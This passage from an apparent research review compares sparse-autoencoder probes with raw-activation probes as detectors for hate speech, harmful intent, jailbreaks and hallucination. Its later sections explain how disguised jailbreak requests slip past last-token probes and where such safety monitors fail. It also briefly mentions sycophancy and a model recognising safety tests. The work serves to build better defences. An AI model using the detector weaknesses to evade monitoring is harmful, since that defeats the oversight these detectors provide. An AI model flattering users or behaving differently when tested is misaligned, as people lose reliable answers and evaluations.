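In the most extensive test, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Some are close to what a safety detector has to do, such as recognising hate speech, toxic chat messages, spam or false answers to questions. Others are less related, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or an address is in Manhattan. The prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

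They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost
- a small neural network

The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three widths, and all the probes used the last token.

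The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help a developer who already had the five baselines. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes included. The difference between the two test AUCs is the developer's gain from adding SAE probes. The researchers call this design the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

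The probe has to be chosen on validation data, before the test. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A developer choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower in the test than with the baseline. A study that trained many SAE probes and reported whichever did best on the test data would never show such a loss.

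With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, although SAE probes helped on a few datasets.

The design has small biases both for and against SAE probes. Each dataset had several candidate SAE probes, which made it more likely that one would win in validation by luck and then do worse on the test set. But Kantamneni and colleagues looked at test scores when they chose which SAEs and how many latents to use, which slightly favors the SAE probes. They also compared SAE probes with baselines directly, without the selection step, and the SAE probes still did worse on average.

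### Scarce, unequal, mislabelled and shifted data

This first result was expected, because an SAE has little room to improve on a raw probe trained on plenty of clean data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the data worse in four ways.

The researchers tested scarce data with 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, and unequal classes by varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes brought no average gain at any training-set size or class balance. The procedure often picked them when there were very few examples, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE probe.

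To test the effect of label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data would contain the same errors, so they skipped the selection step and compared logistic regression with one SAE probe of 128 latents. The SAE probe did better on some datasets but not on average.

To test the probes on shifted data, they trained them normally on eight datasets and tested each on 300 altered examples. Two of the tests used harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tasks, and the other six changed the language or the names. The SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one case it relied on a latent for the phrase "living room" that was inactive on the French translation. Eight datasets is a small sample, but the results are evidence against the idea that a classifier built on concepts would transfer better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of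 classifiers for malicious prompts, found that probes on SAE latents also learn shortcuts specific to a dataset, so using latents doesn't protect against spurious correlations.

Kantamneni and colleagues were more optimistic at first. In a blog post a few months earlier, they tested about 60 datasets and reported that SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. They recommended SAE probes for scarce data and wrong labels. But these percentages don't measure the size of the losses, which were also largest when examples were few. Developers can't tell in advance which datasets SAE probes will win on, and the design of their later study takes this into account. The researchers found that whenever a result seemed to favor SAEs, a stronger baseline removed most or all of the advantage. This included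 two datasets in which latents had revealed faults, because logistic regression could reveal the same faults.

Tyagi and Heimersheim found one possible advantage of SAE probes when real positives are very scarce. In their spam task, SAE probes kept improving as the researchers added 10 or 20 times as many generated positives, while linear probes levelled off and a simpler probe based on class averages got much worse. This result is tentative because it comes from a single task. Their other task, detecting dishonest answers, is similar to earlier work in which Heimersheim, Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect strategic deception.

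### How a weak baseline misleads

Bricken and colleagues found an advantage for max-pooled SAE probes on a single dataset, which may be one of the few that suit SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the baseline was poor because Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations too.

Max pooling raw activations can make a concept seem present when no token contains it. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the concept lies along the direction (1, 1). Each token scores 3 − 3 = 0, so the concept is absent from both. Max pooling takes the highest value in each dimension, which gives (3, 3) and a score of 6. SAE latents are less prone to this problem because each is meant to track one concept and is never negative, so its highest value is the strongest sign of that concept anywhere in the text.

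To measure the effect, Kantamneni and colleagues compared three set-ups on a random sample of their datasets:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| max-pooled | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or max-pooled | last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the third set-up, each side used the version that scored best on validation data. On the hate-speech dataset, last-token logistic regression had an AUC of 0.72, the best SAE probe 0.79 and the attention-pooled probe 0.81. The attention-pooled probe gained more than the SAE probe by using every token, without an SAE, so the SAE probe's lead over logistic regression doesn't show that the SAE helps detect hate speech.

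These percentages are based on very few datasets. The paper describes a sample of 60, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The experiment clearly shows that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often a max-pooled SAE probe would be the best choice.

Baselines on raw activations can differ from each other by much more than this, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the SAE step looks useful. Kramár and colleagues reran 12 of the datasets, covering truthfulness, ethics, news topics and text length, on the same Gemma model. Their own linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, while the logistic regression from the original benchmark had 0.944. Their best design, found with an automated search system called AlphaEvolve, was a further 3.1 percentage points better on average.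 On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, an attention probe reached 0.94, compared with 0.86 in the original benchmark.

### One latent as a detector

If an SAE has a latent for a concept, a developer might not need to train a classifier. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of latents in Gemma SAEs, so each concept supposedly had its own latent. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and each method had 144 labelled training examples per concept. The test set of about 72 examples per concept included hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

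The table gives average AUCs over two layers in each of two Gemma chat models:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the classes' mean activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Single latent chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Single latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The first method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and measures how far each new activation lies along the resulting direction. It has no weights to train, and it did as well as the linear probe.

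The latent that matched the concept's description did far worse than the same SAE's best latent. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the descriptions, which tend to describe particular tokens rather than more abstract concepts. Choosing the latent with labelled examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe, so most of the problem was finding the right latent. They didn't test probes that combine 16 or 128 latents, which might have closed the rest of the gap.

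Word counts did nearly as well as the best latent, perhaps because language models use telltale words when asked to write about a concept. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector has captured the concept itself.

Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most positives and raises few false alarms. On layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for the linear probe and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the latent chosen by its description. The latent did poorly when positives were rare, even though it is rarely active itself.

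### Results in favor of SAE probes

Some studies do report an advantage for SAE probes, including Goodfire's work on personal data. Gallifant and colleagues found one in detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. On the multilingual toxicity task, probes on all the SAE latents, summed over the text and binarised, reached an F1 of 0.85–0.90. Probes on raw activations reached 0.80–0.85, and probes on a few latents chosen by the difference in means reached 0.75–0.80. The order was the same when the researchers trained on only part of the data.

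They also trained probes to predict, from activations on the question, whether Gemma-2-9B's chat version would answer a factual question correctly. F1 was above 0.8 when the prompt included the right background text. SAE latents generally did better than raw activations. Latents from the 2B model predicted the 9B model's correctness about as well as its own latents did.

The comparison has the same imbalance as the second row of the pooling table. The SAE probes combined every token, while the raw probes used only the last one, so some of the SAE probes' advantage may come from pooling. Pooling can't explain all of it, because the SAE probes also beat a baseline that used weighted word counts from the whole text. But Gallifant and colleagues did not include an attention-pooled probe on raw activations, and the word-count baseline is not a substitute for one.

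*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns against attributing the disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues to pooling alone, since those researchers also tested pooled probes. The number of latents is another plausible cause. Gallifant and colleagues used the full set, and their results suggest that selecting only a few loses information on the toxicity task. Their positive result shows that an SAE probe with all its latents can be a good detector, but not that the SAE is responsible for the performance.

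### Later tests and newer SAEs

Most later studies have found a tie or a small advantage for raw activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both kinds of probe scored 92.21 on the task from Kantamneni and colleagues, and SAE latents never did better than raw activations. A slower method that searches for the best combination of latents for each activation reached 92.38. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), found that the SAE probe was less accurate than the raw probe but easier to interpret because it had a few large weights instead of thousands of small ones.

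Two other studies tested whether the advantage of sparse probes comes from the SAE or just from selecting a few informative inputs. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) applied the same selection procedure to SAE latents and to coordinates derived directly from the activation. The activation coordinates gave better detectors than the SAE latents.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) ran the same kind of test on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. It compared eight transcoders with the block's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token. On the 113 datasets, the neurons did as well as the transcoders or better in every model.

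The tasks on which transcoders won were mostly about detecting particular two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more of these. The neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder latents, the text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. A high AUC therefore doesn't prove that an input tracks the concept, and a benchmark that measures only accuracy can't detect the readability that some people want from an SAE probe.

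Better SAEs might change the result, but progress so far is slight. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did a little better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that clearly beat earlier ones on the probing tasks in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

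The benchmark may be too coarse to detect small improvements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures and found the one based on the 113 datasets the most reliable. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE using five latents, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.002. The test also separated very different designs well. But when Chanin trained four similar variants three times each and probed them with 16 latents, a different variant scored highest each time. The comparison of eight designs also used 16 latents, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the comparison could easily have missed a small one.

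### Objections to the negative results

Kantamneni and colleagues used a single layer for every task, chosen because raw probes did best there, which may have favored the raw probes. A concept might have its own latent in one layer but be spread over many latents in another. A bad layer would then hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than a raw probe, which can combine thousands of weak signals. Other evidence suggests that the effect is small. Wu and colleagues tested four combinations of model and layer, and the best single latent scored 0.009 to 0.035 below the linear probe in all four.

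Many of the datasets are also too easy. On 21 of the 46 in the pooling table, last-token logistic regression already had an AUC of 0.99 or higher, which left an SAE probe almost no room to improve. This shrinks any average gain. It doesn't explain why the average was slightly negative, though, and there was much more room for improvement in the tests with scarce training data.

AUC may also be the wrong measure for a detector that has to keep false alarms rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that attention probes trained on balanced data often had high recall at a 1% false-positive rate, even though attention probes had lower AUCs when the classes were unequal. The ranking of SAE and raw probes could also depend on the measure. The 113-dataset study reports only AUC, so it doesn't show which kind of probe would be better at the thresholds real systems use.

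Even a perfect SAE might not improve on a plain linear probe, because a model may have no single feature that matches a human label such as "hate speech". Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and they suggest testing this where the true features are known.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations by adding up 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, so the linear representation hypothesis held by design. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and measured how well single latents detected the features they matched best. The best SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974. Every target was a true feature, so mismatched labels can't explain the gap. Even in conditions that suit them, current SAEs don't recover the features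 accurately enough to match the probes.

These objections narrow the conclusion but don't reverse it. A developer with labelled examples should expect a well-built probe on raw activations to match or beat an SAE probe on most tasks. The results are much less relevant to people who have no labels and want to discover what a model represents, since nobody can train a linear probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

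### A protocol for a fair comparison

A developer who wants to know whether an SAE helps with a particular detector can follow these steps:

1. Use the same model, texts and data splits for both kinds of probe, and let each choose its own layer on validation data.
2. Give both kinds access to the same tokens. If the SAE probe pools the whole text, include an attention-pooled probe on raw activations.
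3. Try about the same number of settings on each side, and count every SAE, layer and number of latents as a setting.
4. Add cheap controls: word counts, text length, and a probe on a few raw coordinates chosen in the same way as the latents.
5. Choose one probe from each side, fix its threshold on validation data, and only then run the test.
6. Repeat this with different random samples of the training data, and report the average difference and its uncertainty instead of the number of wins.
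7. Measure recall at the false-positive rate the system can tolerate, both on ordinary test data and on texts from a different source.
8. Test whether adding the SAE probe to the available options improves the final detector. If it doesn't, use the raw probe unless people need to read the latents.

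## Detecting harmful intent in prompts

A detector for harmful intent identifies when a user is asking for something that would cause or enable harm. Teams at two AI companies tried SAE probes on this task and reached different conclusions. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in October 2024 that SAE latents had a slight advantage in some tests. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a plain linear probe did better, and their team then moved away from SAE research.

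### What the label means

Smith and colleagues labelled prompts by what the user requested, so a harmful prompt was labelled harmful even if a jailbreak worked and the model complied. If they had labelled prompts by whether the model refused, the probe would have learned to predict refusals and would have tended to miss successful jailbreaks, because the model doesn't refuse them.

Labelling the request helps only if harmful and harmless prompts still produce different activations after a jailbreak has succeeded. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that they can, and traced part of the effect to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. Its detector selects the few internal components whose values overlap least between harmful and harmless prompts and combines them into one score. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, cites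 earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which would help explain how a jailbreak can prevent the refusal without removing the signs of harm.

The choice of harmless examples matters too. If they were all recipes and holiday plans, a probe could score almost perfectly by detecting dangerous words, but in use it would flag a nurse checking the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. Good test sets therefore include harmless prompts that look harmful, such as the hard negatives of Smith and colleagues or innocent questions with alarming words, which chatbots often refuse by mistake.

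### A classifier for bioweapons prompts

Anthropic could already train or instruct a model to refuse harmful requests. Bricken and colleagues were interested in classifiers because they might fail on different prompts, so a company could use them alongside those methods. They trained probes on the middle layer of two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. All the training prompts were synthetic. The test prompts came from several other synthetic sets and one set written by humans.

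Max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets, but raw activations did slightly better in Sonnet on the human-written prompts. The human-written set is probably the closest to real use, so its result deserves more weight than any single synthetic result, though a small difference on one set isn't strong evidence.

Latents had the clearest advantage on translated or encoded prompts, where the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90. This means the SAE probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 4% of pairs, compared with 10% for the raw probe. The gap was smaller on the original versions of the prompts. In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. Putting the question in text-message shorthand changed the raw probe's classification, while the SAE probe labelled both versions harmless.

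We would expect this result if latents track the subject of a prompt regardless of its language. But the SAE in this comparison was trained on a mix of 90% biology text, so it had processed a lot of unlabelled material on the topic that the raw probe could not use. This advantage is real, since a company could also train an SAE on text about the topic, but a developer who downloads a general-purpose SAE may not get it. The raw baseline may also have been weak, as Kantamneni and colleagues later argued.

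Bricken and colleagues cautioned that latents add a lot of complexity, and thought raw activations might be preferable when accuracy matters more than the specific benefits of latents. One of those benefits is readability, which helped the team find a spurious correlation in the synthetic data. Decision trees built on latents also outperformed those built on raw activations.

### A test with disguised requests

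Smith and colleagues chose harmful intent because they expected SAEs to do well at it. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few latents should learn fewer spurious correlations than a linear probe and rely on important concepts such as danger or violence, which would also appear in new data. They therefore predicted that the linear probe would do better on familiar data, but that the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar data.

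The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The test examples came from different datasets, including one of prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The test also included two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data, which contained four others. Where the available jailbreaks varied in strength, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training data to make the test harder.

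The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The SAE probes did worse:

- No single latent could separate even the training prompts well, although the best one came close to the linear probe in some cases after the team fine-tuned the SAE on chat data.
- Probes with about five latents closed most of the gap, and those with about 20 could fit the training data.
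- These k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the same sources, but distinctly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution prompts.

Contrary to the prediction, the SAE probe did worse than the linear probe out of distribution. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse out of distribution, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

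The linear probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could not have shown an advantage for SAE probes, though it did show a disadvantage. That score may overstate how well the linear probe detects intent. The researchers added jailbreaks only to harmful prompts, so the probe could have got some of its accuracy by recognising the style of a jailbreak. The hard negatives don't rule this out, because they combined harmful text with an innocuous instruction, and none put a harmless request inside a jailbreak. This might not matter to an operator, since people seldom disguise innocent requests.

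Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training data. Noise is specific to the training examples, spurious correlations hold only for data from the same source, and the true signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe scored well on new prompts from the same sources, so they had enough data to ignore the noise. The SAE probes transferred worse, so they must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal.

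The researchers suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, particularly if it depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the labels, though it would then be surprising that the linear probe transferred so well. The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. The original prediction may also have been wrong, because an SAE can learn a latent for polite phrasing as easily as one for poison, and if both predict the label in training, training a sparse probe does not favour the second. After the experiment, the team was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

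### Why the two studies differ

The two teams disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both found raw activations hard to beat, and Bricken and colleagues found them slightly better on human-written prompts.

Part of the remaining difference may come from where in the prompt the model represents harm. If Gemma gathers this information at the end of the user's turn, as Smith and colleagues suspect, a linear probe can read nearly all of it from one activation, and taking the maximum over the whole prompt adds little. In the bioweapons prompts, the evidence may have been more spread out, which would make max-pooling the latents more useful.

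The SAE probes also differed considerably. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE specialised in bioweapons, and their classifier could use as many latents as the L1 penalty allowed. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned a general SAE on chat data and used at most 50 latents. Bioweapons are a fairly narrow subject, and latents for dangerous pathogens and aerosols cover much of it. Harmful intent in general includes anything from fraud to violence, so a small set of latents is more likely to leave gaps.

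The two tests also changed the prompts differently. One translated them, which changes the wording but keeps the request, and so suits a probe that relies on concepts. The other added jailbreak text, which activates latents unrelated to the request. The Anthropic test also left much more room for improvement, since the raw probe scored 0.90. Because the studies differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

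### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced along with their results that the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. They found the probing results disheartening but wouldn't have changed course because of them alone. Other researchers had reported similar disappointments at about the same time:

- Kantamneni and colleagues found little benefit from SAE probes on their 113 datasets.
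- Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations.
- Another group had poor results when it used SAEs to make a model forget hazardous knowledge.

SAEs also had known flaws, such as seemingly meaningless weak activations and latents that stay inactive on some examples of their concept. Most successes that came with a clear comparison were in niche or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for exploring mysterious failures in models. It said it might return to the subject if someone made significant progress on the flaws.

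Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Marks would see that as a limitation of interpretability in general, not of SAEs in particular. Marks would consider it a fairer test if a person read the latents and decided which ones the probe may use.

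Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied to Marks that a practical tool should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a small gap, but the large one suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was bad at finding it.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues took up the first of these possibilities. The model may have its own concept of harmful intent, which agrees with the benchmark's labels in, say, 98% of cases. A latent that tracked this concept perfectly would still score lower than a linear probe trained on the labels. The commenter suggested testing instead whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to study models, but it is less helpful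 to developers enforcing a written policy. They need a detector that agrees with the policy even where the model's concept differs.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a broader defence of SAEs in *Position*, where they distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In the studies with negative results, researchers named a concept in advance and then tried to detect it, steer with it or remove it. In the studies with positive results, they used the SAE to find concepts, such as what might make people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are especially good at discovery, though they don't rule out progress on known concepts. Harmful intent is a known concept, so this defence gives little support for using SAEs to detect it.

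Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in a third situation, where people know what they are looking for but can't collect data that isolates it. For instance, it might be hard to write examples that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Another participant doubted that this would come up much if researchers put serious effort into their data. This situation hardly applies to ordinary harmful requests, since people can write and label plenty of those.

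In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team stood by its decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes significant tactical errors in the team's 2024 SAE work, when researchers spent much of their time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They learned little from those scores about what SAEs were good for, and far more from practical tests such as the one on harmful intent. The essay also cites a recent example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests. The best method used a direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts, without an SAE. The essay mentions personal data as an interesting counterexample.

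The team published new SAEs despite the lower priority. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from the same month, presents SAEs for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the matching chat model. This kind of adaptation had closed about half the gap in the harmful-intent test.

### A benchmark of jailbreak detectors

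In 2026, Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, extended the comparison to more models. The benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Raw activations gave the better probe in every model:

| Model | AUC, raw activations | AUC, SAE latents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | 0.24 |
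| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.05 |

The gap remained when Rahman tried other layers, wider SAEs, non-linear classifiers and tests on unfamiliar data. That weakens two of the objections to earlier negative results, namely that the researchers had picked a layer that suited raw probes and that they had tried only logistic regression on the latents. Probes that Rahman trained on the latents and raw activations together reached between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance, so adding the latents helped slightly at best and sometimes hurt.

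The size of the gaps is harder to trust than their direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE probe did no better than guessing. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same base model for their general classification tasks and found no comparable collapse, and the k-sparse probes of Smith and colleagues were nearly perfect on familiar prompts. This failure may be due to a mismatch, for example between the SAE's training text and the benchmark prompts. The gap doesn't shrink steadily across the other three models, and each model needs its own SAE, so the small gap in the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't show that the problem lessens as models get larger.

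Rahman's explanation is that SAEs learn to rebuild the largest variations in the activations and drop weaker ones that separate safe from unsafe prompts. Rahman therefore recommends a two-stage detector called InterpGuard. A linear probe on raw activations decides whether to flag a prompt, and the SAE runs only on flagged prompts, to show a reviewer which concepts were active. The probe had an AUC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets it was not trained on.

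In the second stage, 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active latents. This figure would be more informative alongside the rate for harmless prompts that look harmful, since a latent for poisons is presumably active on the nurse's question too. If safety-related concepts are nearly as common in those harmless prompts, they would do little to help a reviewer spot false alarms.

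### Requests that a last-token probe misses

A strong linear probe can still fail if it uses only the last token. Doda tested this with probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks. The probes then scored harmful requests from a separate dataset, first in plain form and then inside jailbreaks that disguised them. They also scored harmless prompts that look harmful. The table shows the share of each group that the probes flagged:

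| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught at least 96% of the plain harmful requests in two other datasets, so they missed disguised requests because of the disguise rather than because the data was unfamiliar. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the disguised requests, but it would also flag even more of the harmless look-alikes.

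Doda's probes first compress the activation to 64 numbers, which discards everything outside a 64-dimensional subspace. Doda calculated the share of several directions' squared length that lies inside this subspace. The share was 9–13% for the average difference between harmful and harmless training prompts, but only 2.4–3.5% for the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have about 1.6%, so the probes could detect almost none of what set the missed jailbreaks apart.

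Giving the probes more capacity didn't reliably help. When Doda widened the compressed layer from 64 to 1,024 numbers, detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. The training data is a more likely cause of the missed requests, since plain prompts don't train a probe to recognize disguised ones. This would also explain why Smith and colleagues' probe worked so well using a single token near the end of the prompt. Its training data included four kinds of jailbreak, and it transferred to two others.

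The probes may miss jailbreaks because the evidence of harmful intent is earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the 696 jailbreaks that the probes missed. In all 279, the probe's score rose above the threshold within the request but was below it at the last token. In Llama, the score averaged 0.998 at its peak within the request and 0.174 at the last token.

Doda tried using the probe's highest score on any token, but this flagged every harmless look-alike as well as every jailbreak. High scores in the middle of a prompt are evidently common, perhaps because the probes were trained only on last tokens, so high scores within the hidden requests are weak evidence that the probes had detected them. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the latents first and then trained a classifier on the pooled values, so their classifier could learn which high values also occur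 in harmless prompts. Doda's result is therefore not evidence against their method.

Doda got much better results by modelling the whole sequence of activations. The method reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which tends to produce its own kind of activation. The score for a prompt of T tokens is

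score = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(sequence) − log p_harmless(sequence)]

where each p is the probability density that one of the models gives to the sequence. The score is high when the activations develop as they typically do in a harmful prompt. With a threshold chosen on plain training prompts, this method flagged 97–98% of the disguised requests and 6–15% of the harmless look-alikes, so it beat the last-token probes on both counts in all three models.

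Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. Only the harmful test requests were disguised, so the high detection rate is hard to interpret. The two sequence models were not trained on jailbreaks, but a long, unusual prompt might fit the model of harmful prompts better regardless of what it requests. Scores tended to rise with prompt length in most of the test sets, with rank correlations of up to 0.48. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would show how much of the detection rate comes from the request itself.

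The finding also adds to the doubts about the comparison by Gallifant and colleagues, whose raw probes used only the last token. If disguised requests are hard to detect at that token, those probes had a disadvantage on jailbreaks that was unrelated to the SAE. An SAE probe restricted to the last token would have the same disadvantage, because its latents are computed from the same activation.

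## Detecting hallucination

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a news article about a town's new mayor and asks how old the mayor is. A hallucination detector could check three different things:

- whether the model has learned the mayor's age
- whether the article contains the answer
- whether the model's reply agrees with the article

The three checks can give different results for the same reply. If the article doesn't mention the mayor's age and the model replies "52", the article doesn't support the reply, even if the mayor is 52. Researchers have tried SAE latents on all three checks and often use the word "hallucination" for all of them, but a detector for one may be useless for another.

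### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track whether a model recognises a name. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

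They then scored each latent by how often it was active on the last token of a name:

separation score = share of known names with the latent active − share of unknown names with the latent active

A latent that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two shares. To find latents for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, to find latents that work for all of them. The best latents were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and the top latent for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

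These latents also affect the model's behavior. The researchers steered the models by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations. When asked for the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst, an unmodified Gemma chat model answered Berlin. With a moderate amount of the unknown-name direction added, it replied that it had no access to such information. Across 100 questions about unknown names, adding more of that direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, while the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The larger addition was a substantial change to the activation, at about twice the activation's own length.

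Part of the mechanism seems to involve attention. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads in later layers move information from the name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model could normally recall facts about it.

Recognising a name is not the same as answering correctly. A model may recognise a player but give the wrong birthplace, or it may fail to recognise the player and sensibly decline to answer. The researchers also removed partly known names, which are probably the hardest cases for a detector.

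Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for latents that predict errors. They used a small Gemma chat model, left out the questions it declined, and took the activation at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the answer. The best latent had an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This is a plausible sign of uncertainty, but the AUC is modest, and the main results include no linear probe for comparison.

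### HalluSAE: 100 latents from 13 layers

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined many latents into a detector for false answers to short factual questions. Their data were answers by Gemma-2-9B, and the errors were wrong numbers or names. They chose the layers first, then the latents.

To choose the layers, they calculated a quantity that they call geometric potential energy:

E = ‖z − μ‖²

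Here z is the list of latents at one layer, and μ is the average of z over true answers. Each layer's energy gap is the average energy of false answers minus that of true ones. The selected range starts at the first of three consecutive layers in which this gap grows and ends where the gap is largest. This gave layers 23 to 35 of 42, over which the gap grew about 21-fold.

The paper compares this growth to a phase transition in physics, but the energy is just a squared distance from the average true answer. Each layer has its own SAE, and activation vectors tend to be longer in later layers, so some of the growth may be unrelated to hallucination.

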